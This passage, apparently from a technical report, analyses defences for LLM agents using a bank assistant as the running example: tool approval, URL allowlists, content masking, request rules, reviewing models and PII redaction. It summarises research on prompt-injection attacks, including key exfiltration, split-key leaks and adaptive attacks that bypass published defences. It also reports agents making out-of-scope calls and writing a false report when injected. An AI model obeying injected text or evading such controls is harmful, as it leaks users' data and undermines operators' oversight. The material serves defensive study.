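The proof about exact approvals takes the approval itself as trustworthy. Suppose instead that bank staff catch each bad refund request with probability 0.9, independently of the others. The 90 per cent is an illustration, not a measured rate. The chance that they let at least one of *n* bad requests through is 1 − 0.9ⁿ:

| Bad requests in one run | Chance that at least one gets through |
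|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 3 | 27% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 20 | 88% |

If the bank's code ends every run after three requests, the risk per run can't exceed 27 per cent. Without a cap, the staff would have to catch 99.95 per cent of bad requests to keep the risk to 1 per cent in a run with 20 of them.

The cap works only if the attacker can't start again. Over ten runs of three requests, the chance that at least one of the 30 requests succeeds is 96 per cent. The bank should therefore count requests by customer or by merchant, not by conversation. Ending the run as soon as staff catch one bad request works better than a cap of three, because the attacker then succeeds only if the first request gets through, which has a 10 per cent chance. However, a false alarm then cuts off an honest customer.

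The weakest assumption is that attempts are independent, as it was for repeated merchant notes. If one trick in ten always fools the staff and the rest always fail, repeating a single trick leaves the risk at 10 per cent, however many times it is tried. An adaptive attack or a tired reviewer can raise the risk above the formula's estimate. David C expects attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack, and recommends logging failed tool calls so that the operator can respond before an attack succeeds.

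### What each control would need

Ordinary code can enforce a narrow rule for each of the four controls. A promise that no private data will leak needs much more:

| Control | What code can ensure | What a guarantee against leakage would also need |
|---|---|---|
| Tool approval | No covered call runs unless somebody has approved its exact arguments | A reviewer who never errs, and no information in timing or refusals |
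| URL allowlist | The tool contacts no unlisted address | No outsider who can observe which listed address it fetches, or whether it fetches one |
| Deny selectors | The script omits every element that matches | Complete and correct labels after every redesign, and no other route for the same text |
| Browser-side redaction | The software replaces every value it detects | Perfect detection, including of private facts that have no fixed form |

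Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) warn in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* that even a vigilant person may approve an email that carries private data in characters the screen doesn't show. Approving a tool call's exact arguments therefore helps only if the reviewer can see what they contain.

Testing each tool separately isn't enough either. Dongol gives an example of an agent that is secure with only an inbox tool or only a web-fetch tool, but leaks a secret when it has both. The inbox brings in the attacker's instruction and the fetch tool sends the secret out. This is a formal counterpart to Willison's warning about combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication.

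### Adding layers or removing access

No operator can meet all these conditions, so one practical response is to combine imperfect controls. OpenAI describes its URL check as one of several layers, along with model training, monitoring and continual attack testing.

Layered controls stop more attacks when they fail for different reasons. If two controls each stop 90 per cent of attacks, 1 per cent get past both when their failures are independent, but 10 per cent do when the same attacks beat both. A deny selector that breaks after a redesign and a staff member who overlooks a wrong amount fail for largely unrelated reasons, but two language models that read the same merchant note may well make the same mistake.

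In his December 2025 guidance for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, David C accepts that some risk will remain and gives limiting the system's actions priority over keeping malicious text out. He compares the model to a "confused deputy", a program tricked into using its privileges for someone who lacks them. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable", so the operator has to reduce the chance of an attack and the harm it can do. He advises against relying on lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways, and he distrusts any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection.

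He also endorses a rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges should drop to that person's. After reading a merchant's note, the bank's assistant could do only what the bank would let that merchant do. After reading notes from twenty merchants, it would keep only the powers that all twenty share. This is close to the other practical response, which is to remove the dangerous combination of access.

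Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make the fullest case for doing so. They think that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current kinds of language model. They would rather build agents for narrower tasks, on the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any harmful action. They describe six designs that apply this principle to different degrees:

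| Design | How it works | What an injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action-selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never reads the results | Nothing through the results |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its tool calls before reading untrusted text | Change the contents of those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer | Falsify the answer about its own document |
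| Dual LLM | One model has tools, and another without tools reads the untrusted text | Corrupt the text that the second model produces |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, which then handles the untrusted text | Change the text that the program passes on |
| Context-minimisation | The software deletes the user's question before the model writes its reply | Influence the lookup that came before the deletion |

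One of their case studies is a furniture shop's customer-service chatbot. A customer can easily fool a classifier that rejects off-topic questions by putting a permitted question and a forbidden one in the same message. Their preferred design matches each message against a list of approved requests, which is safer but rejects honest questions that nobody anticipated. If a model has to summarise the result, the software can first delete the customer's message so that no instruction in it can affect the summary. The case assumes that the shop's reference material contains no product reviews. The bank's payment records do contain text written by outsiders, so the bank would need to remove the merchant notes before adopting the same design.

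Restricting access is the stronger response where it is feasible, because it doesn't depend on how clever the injection is. But the operator loses useful functions, and somebody still has to find every route by which data can leave. Restricting access also doesn't make the other controls unnecessary. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues recommend sandboxes and user confirmation as far as possible for every agent, including those built on their six designs.

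The bank could give one assistant the payment records without the merchant notes, and withhold the page-fetch and refund tools from it. A second assistant, on a page with no account data, could answer questions about shops' returns policies. Customers would request a refund by choosing the payment in an ordinary form, and staff would review the request. The bank would still need its filter on the first assistant's replies and its rules for keeping the card number from the model provider. Customers could no longer ask one assistant whether Tuesday's £38 purchase can still be returned to the shop.

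## Attack tests with the controls on and off

In an attack test, testers run the same assistant with a control off and then on, and count how many attacks succeed each time. This can check assumptions that a proof relies on, such as that the checking code is correct. But the results hold only for the attacks, models and tasks tested.

### Thirty-three attacks on four kinds of check

For *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026) built an artificial workplace with 13 tasks and 12 tools. Five tools read material such as emails and web pages, and the other seven send or change something. In each task, the agent has to read a source that contains an injected instruction. An attack succeeds if any tool call that runs goes beyond what the user's request authorised. A separate program judges this without input from the defence.

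The team wrote four checkers that examine each proposed call before it runs. The first, a plain tool allowlist, checks only the tool's name. The second also checks the arguments, but naively. The third is a hardened version of the second that accounts for disguised addresses and file paths. The fourth ties permissions to the task and stops confidential data from leaving. At the bank, a task-bound permission might allow a refund of Tuesday's £38 payment but no other refund.

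Of 33 attack variants that would do harm if they ran, the tool allowlist would admit 27, the naive checks 18, the hardened checks 6 and the task-bound permissions 1. The allowlist admits so many because an attacker often wants the same tool that the task needs, with different arguments. Some of the variants that the naive checks admit and the hardened checks block exploit careless address matching, which accepts `notbank.example` as the bank.

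No language model took part in this count, so it tests only the checking code. The near-perfect score for task-bound permissions is partly a result of the test's design, because those permissions match the list the scoring program uses to decide what the user authorised. A bank would have to work out the right permissions from each customer's question and could get them wrong. The team also wrote all 13 tasks itself and didn't weight them by how often such attacks occur.

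### Runs with two small models

Aljumaily and colleagues then ran the tasks with two real models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B, which anyone can download. Both are very small by current standards. For each model and defence, there were 156 runs with an attack and 78 without. The table shows how often the attacker's goal was reached:

| Defence | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 86% |
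| Warning in the prompt | 65% | 55% |
| Warning, with outside text marked | 42% | 40% |
| Outside text marked, plus a detector | 10% | 0% |
| Tool allowlist | 42% | 67% |
| Naive argument checks | 10% | 21% |
| Hardened argument checks | 9% | 22% |
| Task-bound permissions | 1% | 8% |

With task-bound permissions on, the models still proposed the attacker's call in 64 and 84 per cent of runs, but the code blocked nearly all of those calls. With both models, the attacks that succeeded (2 with the smaller model and 12 with the larger) all came from a single task, in which the agent had permission to write a report and the injected text got it to write a false one.

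Hardened checks had done much better than naive ones on the 33 variants, but the two scored about the same here because these attacks didn't vary the form of their arguments to get around a check.

The smaller model also made unauthorised calls in 40 per cent of the runs without an attack. Task-bound permissions blocked those calls, and the share of ordinary tasks the model completed rose from 50 to 71 per cent. Each model served as its own detector. When the team added the detector and marked outside text, the smaller model's share fell to 44 per cent, while the larger model completed nearly everything in both cases. The same design can therefore make one model much less useful without affecting another.

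### Why fixed attacks say little about adaptive ones

With the larger model, the detector let through no attacks and the task-bound permissions let through 8 per cent. These results are not enough to conclude that the detector is safer, because nobody revised the attack texts after seeing what it caught.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues adapted their attacks to 12 published defences and got past most of them more than 90 per cent of the time, although most had reported attack success rates near zero. A fixed test averages over attacks written without the defence in mind, but an attacker cares only about the best attack. If a detector catches 99 of 100 phrasings, it scores very well on the test, but an attacker who finds the hundredth can put it in every merchant note.

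Adapting also helps attackers against ordinary code, up to a point. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated an attacker who makes up to 25 attempts, tries several forms of each argument and remembers which ones failed. The checkers were real code, but a formula decided when the simulated model obeyed. The attacker eventually beat the naive checks in 85 per cent of campaigns, the hardened checks in 31 per cent and the task-bound permissions in 8 per cent. The 8 per cent represents one task in 13, the false report described earlier. Once an attacker has found every gap in a set of rules, further attempts gain nothing. More attempts may still help against a detector, because nobody can list all the phrasings that might fool it.

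Every defence inside the model also failed completely against this attacker in the simulation, but only because the formula assumed that such defences weaken with each attempt. The real runs don't support that assumption. In a separate measurement on the smaller model, one phrasing worked in half of the trials, while another that the formula ranked as stronger worked in 4 per cent. Nasr and colleagues' attacks on real defences are better evidence than this simulation.

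### A simulated reviewer and an approval cap

Aljumaily and colleagues tested human approval only in simulation. Their simulated reviewer starts by catching 90 per cent of bad requests, and catches fewer as the workload and the number of requests grow. The results therefore don't measure how real reviewers behave.

The simulated attacker controls the model completely and keeps making requests. With a reviewer and no checking code, a severe action, such as a changed machine setting, got through in every episode. A cap on requests, after which the code refuses everything that would need approval, helped a great deal:

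| Requests allowed per episode | Episodes with a severe action | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 100% | 99.5% |
| 4 | 73% | 99.5% |
| 2 | 37% | 99.4% |
| 1 | 17% | 95.4% |

The task-bound permissions alone blocked every severe action, so sending only the most serious calls to a reviewer added no protection. When the reviewer also checked milder, permitted actions that the agent attempted after reading untrusted text, the attacker's success rate fell from 23 to 9 per cent.

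This suggests giving people the decisions that code can't make. At the bank, staff would judge whether the customer's complaint is believable and leave the size of the refund to code. But the rules have to be complete. In the simulation, omitting each rule with a one-in-five probability raised the average harm under the task-bound permissions from 0.69 to 1.62 on a ten-point scale.

### Masking text written by outsiders

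The closest research counterpart to a deny selector is Untrusted Content Masking, a method for agents that operate websites (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees*, 2026). The site's owner marks every element whose content they can't vouch for. A script then shows the agent a labelled placeholder, such as `merchant-name:3`, in place of each marked element. It also checks for marked elements that the page adds later. The agent still sees the site's own buttons, menus and text.

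When a task requires the hidden text, the agent can ask a quarantined model a question about one element. This model works like the separate model without tools in FIDES. The software rejects any answer that isn't yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from at most ten options. The agent can ask about each element only five times, which makes it harder to extract free text piece by piece.

Booking.com, Reddit and GitLab (where programmers store and discuss code) are large sites, and each took 15 to 30 CSS selectors to mark by hand. The bank's account page has far fewer kinds of outside text, so it would probably need fewer selectors.

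For the attack test, the team used a copy of GitLab and 12 attacker goals from WASP, a published set of attacks on web agents. The goals include deleting a project and giving an outsider access to one. The original attacks no longer worked on recent models, so the team made them less conspicuous and had another model rewrite them over as many as five rounds. The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4, which is now an old model:

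| Defence | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 17% |
| Warning in the prompt | 8% |
| Masking, with one element wrongly marked as trusted | 6% |
| Masking, with correct labels | 0% |

The agent never received the injected text, so the 0 per cent follows from the design and mainly confirms that the software works as intended. The 17 per cent is a minimum, because stronger attacks might have succeeded more often. The other figures have margins of five to eight points, so the test can't distinguish the 6 per cent from the 8 per cent. One wrong label therefore made a guarantee only about as effective as a warning. Nikolić and colleagues think even that remaining protection may have come from the warning about hostile content in the agent's instructions.

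A model could propose selectors for sites whose owners won't mark their pages. The team tested this with all the text removed from the page, so that injected text couldn't influence the labelling. They treated all the elements with the same tag and class as one group. The model missed 5.8 per cent of the untrusted groups on Booking.com, 8.5 per cent on GitLab and none on Reddit. It also hid some safe groups, including 19.2 per cent of those on GitLab. These miss rates don't measure the risk of attack, because an attacker needs only one missed group that outsiders can write in, and can look for it.

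Agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it across ten purpose-built sites, including a bank, but at 1.05 to 1.84 times the price. On GitLab, masking made 4 of 41 kinds of task impossible because they needed free text from outsiders, such as a contributor's name. The proposed solution is to show the user this text and pass it on only if the user approves, which makes the protection depend on a person again.

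Attackers can still supply a wrong value. Suppose an agent looks for a project in a masked list by asking whether each entry is the right one, and stops at the first yes. An attacker who can corrupt the answer about their own project can get the agent to invite the user's colleague to it. At the bank, a corrupted yes could lead the assistant to propose refunding the wrong payment. Nikolić and colleagues suggest asking about every candidate and treating two yeses as a sign of tampering. They found these attacks by having a model imagine an attacker with full control over the answers, so the exercise shows that the attacks are possible but not how often they would work.

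### Rules for requests instead of buttons

Masking limits what an agent reads, but a browser agent that has gone wrong for some other reason can still click. In *CELLMATE*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) first tried to stop an agent from opening a particular website directly, but the agent used a search engine and clicked on the result. Because an agent can reach the same place by many routes, they moved the control from clicks to the requests the browser sends to a website's server.

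In this system, a website's developers list the requests that matter and give each a plain name, such as "place order". They also write rules that allow a request, refuse it or allow it on a condition, such as a total of no more than $50. A browser extension checks every request against the rules chosen for the task. An agent could get around the $50 limit by placing two orders of $49, so the extension can also count requests. The bank's refund limit has the same gap, since several small refunds can each fall within it.

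A rule of this kind can still work after a redesign that makes `#freeze-card` inadequate. If the page gains a second button for freezing the card, both buttons will normally send the same request, so the rule covers both. But if the developers add a "replace card" button and forget to list its request, the rule won't cover it.

Meng and colleagues tested the system with 12 scripts, one for each of WASP's attacker goals on GitLab. The scripts carried out the attacks directly, as if the agent had already followed the attacker's instructions, so the model's own resistance couldn't improve the result. The rules allowed only reading and writing GitLab issues, which are reports of bugs and requests. All 12 attacks failed, but each needed an action that the rules forbade, so the test didn't measure protection against an attacker who only wants the agent to post a misleading comment. Checking the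 requests added 7.25 to 15 per cent to page-loading time, depending on how many requests the list contained.

Code enforces the rules, but a model chooses them to suit the user's task. Three leading models of 2025 chose the right set for at least 94 per cent of tasks in every category tested. Some errors gave the agent more permissions than it needed, so the system asks the user to confirm the chosen rules. The team did not test how well users check them.

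### Outbound requests with and without an allowlist

*Silent Egress* tested the leak that a URL allowlist is meant to stop. Its agent received a secret key and a request to summarise a web page. The page contained an instruction to send the key to the attacker's server. The agent ran on a small 7B model, the larger of the two that Aljumaily and colleagues used. It leaked data in 423 of 480 runs, or 88 per cent, and in none of 120 runs with harmless pages. In 95 per cent of the successful attacks, the user's summary looked normal.

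In some runs, the page contained instructions for the agent to split the key into four pieces and send each in a separate request. This attack failed more often, because the model had to carry out more steps. When it worked, each request contained only a few characters of the key, which a filter for complete keys could easily miss.

The team then tried several defences, with 30 runs each, against the simplest form of the attack:

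| Defence | Runs in which the agent tried to send data | Runs in which data got out |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Warning in the prompt | 67% | 67% |
| Tags around the web text | 100% | 100% |
| Warning and tags | 57% | 57% |
| Domain allowlist | 100% | 0% |

The allowlist blocked every request but didn't make the model less susceptible to the attack. The test was easy because the attacker's domain wasn't on the list. The team didn't test allowed sites that redirect visitors elsewhere or rent space to attackers. A defence that the paper calls "redirect detection" also had an attack success rate of 0 per cent, but it blocks suspicious-looking addresses, such as those containing the word "steal", rather than following redirects. An attacker can avoid that filter by choosing another word.

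The results for filters that inspect outgoing data are harder to interpret. With a keyword filter, no data got out, but the agent tried to send data in only 23 per cent of runs. A filter that acts after the model has written its request shouldn't change how often the model tries, so something else probably differed between the conditions. The set-up also favoured the attacker, with the secret in plain view and very few instructions to the agent, so ordinary deployments may leak less than 88 per cent of the time.

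### Models that review tool calls

Unlike these tests, AmPermBench covers the reviewing models that have replaced many approval prompts in coding agents. Ji and colleagues created it in 2026 from 128 software-maintenance tasks, such as cancelling jobs and deleting old files, each with clear limits on what the agent may change. In their test of Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewing model approved most of the actions that exceeded those limits, and many changes never reached the reviewing model.

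In November, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) extended the test to Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*. The products' reviewers approved 54, 93 and 80 per cent of out-of-scope actions respectively, and blocked between 10 and 37 per cent of authorised ones. The team found no significant evidence that any of the reviewers could tell the two kinds of action apart on these tasks.

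Much of this failure came from limits that users had not stated. In one task, a user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of tickets. The agent proposes to delete a colleague's files as well, and the reviewer agrees. The benchmark's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request does not include that limit. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the tools had returned. A careful person with the same information might have approved many of them too.

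The team then added the missing rules to the requests and had each product judge the same recorded actions again. Because the reviewers' verdicts vary from one run to the next, the team also repeated the test with the original requests:

| Product | Out-of-scope actions approved, original request | With rules stated | Authorised actions blocked, original request | With rules stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
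| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

Stating the rules reduced both bad approvals and wrongful blocks. A stronger reviewing model didn't reliably help. For Codex, bad approvals rose from 77 to 82 out of 84. For Claude Code, they fell from 10 to 1 out of 24, but only because the stronger model refused to give a verdict in the second stage of review, which the product treats as a block. On a separate set of 224 authorised actions, wrongful blocks rose from 23 to 134.

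Some errors remained even when the rules were clear. Codex's reviewer rates how well the request authorises an action and how risky the action is. In one run, it rated 30 out-of-scope actions low on authorisation and medium on risk, then approved 16 of them. The reasons it gave were mostly that the damage would be small or reversible. A bank's reviewing model could approve an unauthorised £5 refund on the same grounds, so code should enforce the authorisation rule separately.

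Other errors came from missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the job's owner appears in an earlier tool result. The reviewers in Claude Code and Qwen Code don't read tool results. When tested under a common procedure with the rules stated, reviewing models missed 60 per cent of out-of-scope job cancellations without those results and 4 per cent with them. The bank's refund tool also takes a payment number, so its reviewer would need the payment records, with the merchant notes removed because they could mislead it.

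Every out-of-scope action in this study's results came from an ordinary request, although the team also ran 244 combinations of a task and a prompt injection on each product. The study therefore isn't an attack test, and its high error rates don't show how often an attacker could deceive the reviewers. Nobody in the study adapted an attack to the reviewers either. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the rules stated, they proposed no out-of-scope actions in 384 runs, so stating the rules may have helped more than improving the reviewer.

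### How flow control reduces the number of approvals

Another way to reduce the burden on people is to ask them only about calls that the rules can't clear. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* measured how many questions this saves. Its agent, Prudentia, adds planning to FIDES's labels. Prudentia knows which calls would need approval and tries to finish the task without them. The team counted the approvals that four agents needed on the AgentDojo tasks they completed, using OpenAI's o3-mini, a model from early 2025:

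| Agent | Approvals needed | Tasks completed without any approval |
|---|---|---|
| Asks before every consequential call | 48.2 | 24.3% |
| Asks only when the labels fail a check | 32.4 | 35.5% |
| FIDES, which also hides untrusted text | 18.8 | 50.1% |
| Prudentia | About 17 | 59.1% |

With another model, o4-mini, Prudentia's advantage over FIDES was larger, with Prudentia needing 19.2 approvals and FIDES 36.8. Prudentia also completed slightly fewer tasks, 73.2 per cent to 75.7. The count covers only completed tasks, so an agent that fails a difficult task avoids the approvals it would have needed, but the small difference in completion rates can't account for a reduction in approvals of nearly half.

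Part of the saving comes from Prudentia's ability to ask the user to vouch for an email instead of approving each action separately. After reading an email that lists ten jobs, an agent normally needs ten approvals. If the user vouches for the email, all ten actions may run. This is convenient when the email is genuine, but if the user vouches for a poisoned one, that single mistake allows every action. The bank shouldn't let customers vouch for merchant notes this way, because customers can't know what a note is meant to do.

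The team also ran Prudentia on WASP's 84 attack cases. The attacks diverted an unprotected agent in 15 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model and website, but never diverted Prudentia, which needed no approvals. The user only asked the agent to comment on a post or vote for it, so the agent never had to read the hidden text. For AgentDojo, the team counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that a person would stop any harmful call. The results show that flow control leaves people fewer decisions, but not whether they make those decisions better.

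### What depends on the model and what depends on code

An attack success rate depends on both whether the model proposes a harmful call and whether the control would let it run. If a model ignores an injection, even a useless control scores well. *Ajar* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) separates the two by presenting calls directly to five defences, including calls that no model had proposed. It uses 10,471 such tests, generated from AgentDojo's 97 ordinary tasks.

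In one task, the user's rent has gone up and the agent must change a standing payment to 1,200. The team offered each defence the correct call and three versions with wrong amounts: zero, a hundredth of a unit, and ten times the new rent. Progent, which has a model write an allowlist for each task, permitted all four. CaMeL, which tracks where data came from, refused all four, including the correct one. Permission Assistant, in which a model judges every call, judged all four correctly. Claude Code's auto mode judged the three it received correctly. One example isn't enough to rank the defences, and the benchmark's checks confirm only 27 per cent of the labels in the full set. But the example does show that a defence can stop an attack in one test and still permit other harmful calls.

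The fifth defence, AC4A, is an access-control system whose ordinary code enforces a policy that a model writes at the start of each task. It permitted all four payments when Claude Sonnet 5 wrote the policy and refused all four when the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote it, although the enforcement code was the same. Enforcement code can therefore give the same verdict whatever the model was told and still depend on a model for its policy.

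The other studies divide in a similar way:

| Control | What code settled | What still depended on a model or a person |
|---|---|---|
| Task-bound permissions | Which actions could run | How often the agent wrote a false report |
| Content masking | Whether marked text reached the agent | The quarantined model's answers, and any automatic labels |
| Request-level rules | Which listed requests left the browser | The choice of rules for the task |
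| Domain allowlist | Which servers received data | How often the agent tried to send it |
| Reviewing model | Which calls went to review | Every verdict |
| Prudentia | Which calls needed approval | How many such calls the plan contained, and each approval |

When the bank's provider replaces the model, the bank has to measure everything in the right-hand column again, because the same detector design let through 10 per cent of attacks with one Qwen model and none with the other. The middle column changes when somebody edits the page, the rules or the checking code. The bank can test those changes without relying on a model to attempt the forbidden actions, by using scripts that attempt them directly, as Meng and colleagues did.

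## How well redaction finds and hides personal data

Testers measure a redaction detector by its recall and precision. Recall is the share of the sensitive values in a text that the detector finds, and every value it misses goes to the provider. Precision is the share of the strings it hides that are sensitive, and every false alarm withholds harmless text from the model. Suppose the bank's customers type 100 sensitive values in a day and the detector hides 120 strings, 90 of them correctly. Its recall is 90 per cent and its precision is 75 per cent. Many studies combine the two in an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which here is 0.82.

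F1 gives missed personal data and false alarms equal weight, but the bank should give more weight to missed data. It can't take back a leaked card number, whereas wrongly hiding an order number only spoils an answer. False alarms can still make a chatbot useless. In *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026), the best version of Presidio, a widely used open-source redaction tool, found 78.1 per cent of the personal data in tutoring chats. But only about a quarter of what Presidio hid was personal, because it often mistook mathematics for identifiers. A redaction tool could make similar mistakes on the bank's account page, which is also full of harmless numbers.

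### Small detectors on clean text

Anyone can download OpenAI's Privacy Filter, a detector small enough to run in a browser or on a laptop. It looks for eight kinds of data, including names, addresses, account numbers and passwords. *Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (De Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.0 per cent recall and 94.0 per cent precision on PII-Masking-300k, a large set of synthetic texts in six European languages. Those figures count tokens, so a half-hidden card number gets half credit. Recall by language, which appears to count whole values, ranges from 93.7 per cent in Dutch to 96.9 per cent in French.

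The team also tested how much the detector relies on nearby words. It wrote short English examples in which a phrase such as "my home landline number" came before the value, came after it or was missing. The table shows recall:

| Kind of value | Phrase before | Phrase after | No phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account number | 100.0% | 91.6% | 79.7% |
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Date | 89.4% | 49.6% | 22.0% |
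| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| All eight kinds | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

This matters on web pages, where a heading and its value are often in different elements. If the bank's script sends the detector one table cell at a time, the input probably resembles that in the last column. The script should therefore send each heading together with its value.

Unusual formats also lowered recall, to 67.4 per cent when digits were written as words and 63.1 per cent when odd spacing split the value. In further synthetic tests, recall ranged from 80.1 per cent in Hausa to 93.1 per cent in Portuguese. De Bourcy and colleagues warn against treating the filter as a guarantee of anonymity, and advise extra caution in financial work, where both kinds of error are harmful.

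### Support messages and financial documents

Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, tested the same detector on 32 data sets in 14 languages. Four of the English results show how much the type of text matters:

| Text | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| General synthetic text | 86.2% | 84.9% | 0.855 |
| Customer support | 46.2% | 84.1% | 0.596 |
| Financial documents | 63.8% | 49.0% | 0.554 |
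| Medical consultations | 32.4% | 81.8% | 0.464 |

Uppala counts a value as found only if the detector marks its exact start and end, so in some of these misses the detector did mark part of the value. The financial result should still worry the bank, because the F1 score for account numbers fell from 0.958 on the general text to 0.389 on the financial documents. The detector also missed details in ordinary prose, such as employers' names. In the customer support text, more than half of what it hid didn't count as personal data.

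*Locale-Conditioned Few-Shot Prompting Mitigates Demonstration Regurgitation in On-Device PII Substitution* (2026) reports a separate test on 100 synthetic samples, with 61.9 per cent precision and 62.7 per cent recall. Addresses outside the English format were the largest group of misses.

Perplexity's detector also scores much better on the popular benchmark than on other text. The detector, *pplx-pii-masking*, is a model for conversational data with about 600 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). A compressed version for Apple computers, *pplx-pii-masking-MLX*, takes up 779 megabytes. This version has an F1 score of about 0.95 on a public synthetic set from AI4Privacy, but on Perplexity's own 13,479 documents its precision is 41.0 per cent and its recall 74.8 per cent, counted by character. Compressing the model further, to four bits per parameter, ruined its accuracy,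 which limits how small a download the bank could offer its customers.

Training on local examples helps more than choosing the detector with the best headline score. In Uppala's tests, an older multilingual model overtook Privacy Filter on the general synthetic text after training on about 500 labelled examples. For support messages in French, German and Spanish, 100 were enough. Training also improved Privacy Filter, whose F1 score on a set of legal and medical questions rose from 0.545 to 0.962 after the OpenAI team trained it on a tenth of the available examples. Much of that gain came from learning the set's own rule, which counts only the question writer's details as private. The bank would have to label a few hundred support messages itself and decide what it wants hidden.

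### Disagreement over what counts

Hsu and Berlin (2026), in *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels*, measured false alarms on 100,000 real conversations donated by users. They adjusted each detector so that, for each kind of data, it wrongly flagged at most one in 1,000 of these conversations. At that setting, their own 141-million-parameter detector found 97.6 per cent of the card numbers in the synthetic AI4Privacy texts. Two larger detectors, from NVIDIA and Fastino, found 68.5 and 56.8 per cent respectively. Because recall was measured on synthetic text, these results don't show how many genuine disclosures any of the detectors would miss.

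The small detector found at least 96.9 per cent of card, social security and tax numbers in each of six European languages, but only about 65 per cent in Hindi and Telugu.

Some of these scores depend heavily on who labelled the texts. Hsu and Berlin had a language model relabel them under stricter written rules. Their detector's recall for social security numbers was 23.7 per cent with the original labels and 92.3 per cent with the new ones, although its output was identical. One disputed sentence is a reminder to bring "YV9022888", which was originally labelled a passport number although the sentence doesn't mention a passport. When two other language models judged a sample of the disputed cases, they agreed with the new labels about 70 per cent of the time.

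Under the new rules, a number described in the text as a card number counts even if it fails the Luhn check. A detector trained this way could catch a mistyped card number that a checksum would miss. But the rules also exclude a valid card number described as an order number, which a checksum would catch. The bank could run both and hide whatever either one finds, but this would cause more false alarms.

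### Ten fields in one session

A detector with 98 per cent recall sounds almost perfect. Suppose a session contains ten sensitive fields and the detector's errors are independent. The chance that it hides all ten is 0.98¹⁰, or about 0.82, so at least one field leaks in about 18 per cent of sessions:

| Recall per field | Sessions that leak at least one of ten fields |
|---|---|
| 99.9% | 1% |
| 99% | 10% |
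| 98% | 18% |
| 96% | 34% |
| 90% | 65% |
| 75% | 94% |

Errors are unlikely to be independent, since a detector that misses one oddly spaced number will tend to miss the next. In the extreme case, where it catches or misses all ten fields together, only 2 per cent of sessions leak, but those sessions leak every field. The average is 0.2 leaked fields per session whether errors are independent or occur together, so a bank with 10,000 sessions a day would send its provider about 2,000 unhidden values a day.

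The bank can avoid most of this for its own customers by searching for the exact names and numbers it has on record. It then needs the detector mainly for other people's details and for mistyped values.

### Finding private data on a screen

An agent that works from screenshots needs a detector that can find private details in an image. *WebPII* (Zhao, 2026) presents 44,865 synthetic images of shopping pages, most with partly filled or empty forms, so that a detector can learn to cover a field before the customer finishes typing. Zhao's detector, WebRedact, takes about 20 milliseconds per image on an ordinary processor. On Amazon-style pages, which were left out of its training data, it scored 0.753 out of 1 for drawing boxes in the right places, compared with 0.357 for the best method that extracts text and then classifies it.

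However, Zhao trained WebRedact to label personal data, product descriptions and order details all as "text". The score therefore shows that WebRedact can find the parts of a shopping page that vary, but not that it can tell a customer's address from a product description.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *GUIGuard-Bench*, break the task into three stages. Software recognises the private regions, covers them on the user's device, and then lets a remote model act on the altered screenshot. The team collected 4,080 screenshots from 241 agent tasks on Android phones and PCs, and people marked the private regions. Eight models that read images could often tell that a screenshot contained something private, but struggled to find it:

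| Average of eight models | Android | PC |
|---|---|---|
| Judged correctly whether the screenshot held private data | 89.0% | 63.3% |
| Found each private item | 52.9% | 13.5% |
| Also gave its type, risk and relevance to the task correctly | 8.8% | 0.6% |

An item counted as found only if both the text and the box closely matched the human label. That is mostly fair, because a misplaced box leaves private text visible. However, a box that was only too large would also fail. PC screens were harder, probably because they show more text and more private details. A bank's account page on a laptop is more like those screens than like a phone app.

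For the last stage, the team replayed recorded tasks and compared the plans that each model wrote from covered and uncovered screenshots. A judging model scored their similarity from 0 to 4, with 3 as a pass. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored highest, at 2.83, while UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model built for operating screens, scored 0.55. Covering private regions also made it harder to find the right place to click. On 970 Android screenshots, Claude's accuracy fell from 96.5 to 70.6 per cent when black boxes covered those regions. Because the tasks were recordings, these figures don't measure how many tasks an agent would have completed.

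Covering only some of the private regions is a poor compromise. In tests on Android, one small agent's plans got worse fastest as the covered share rose to about 60 per cent, and more slowly after that. An operator who covers half the regions therefore accepts most of the loss in plan quality and still exposes the other half.

### Placeholders that an agent can use

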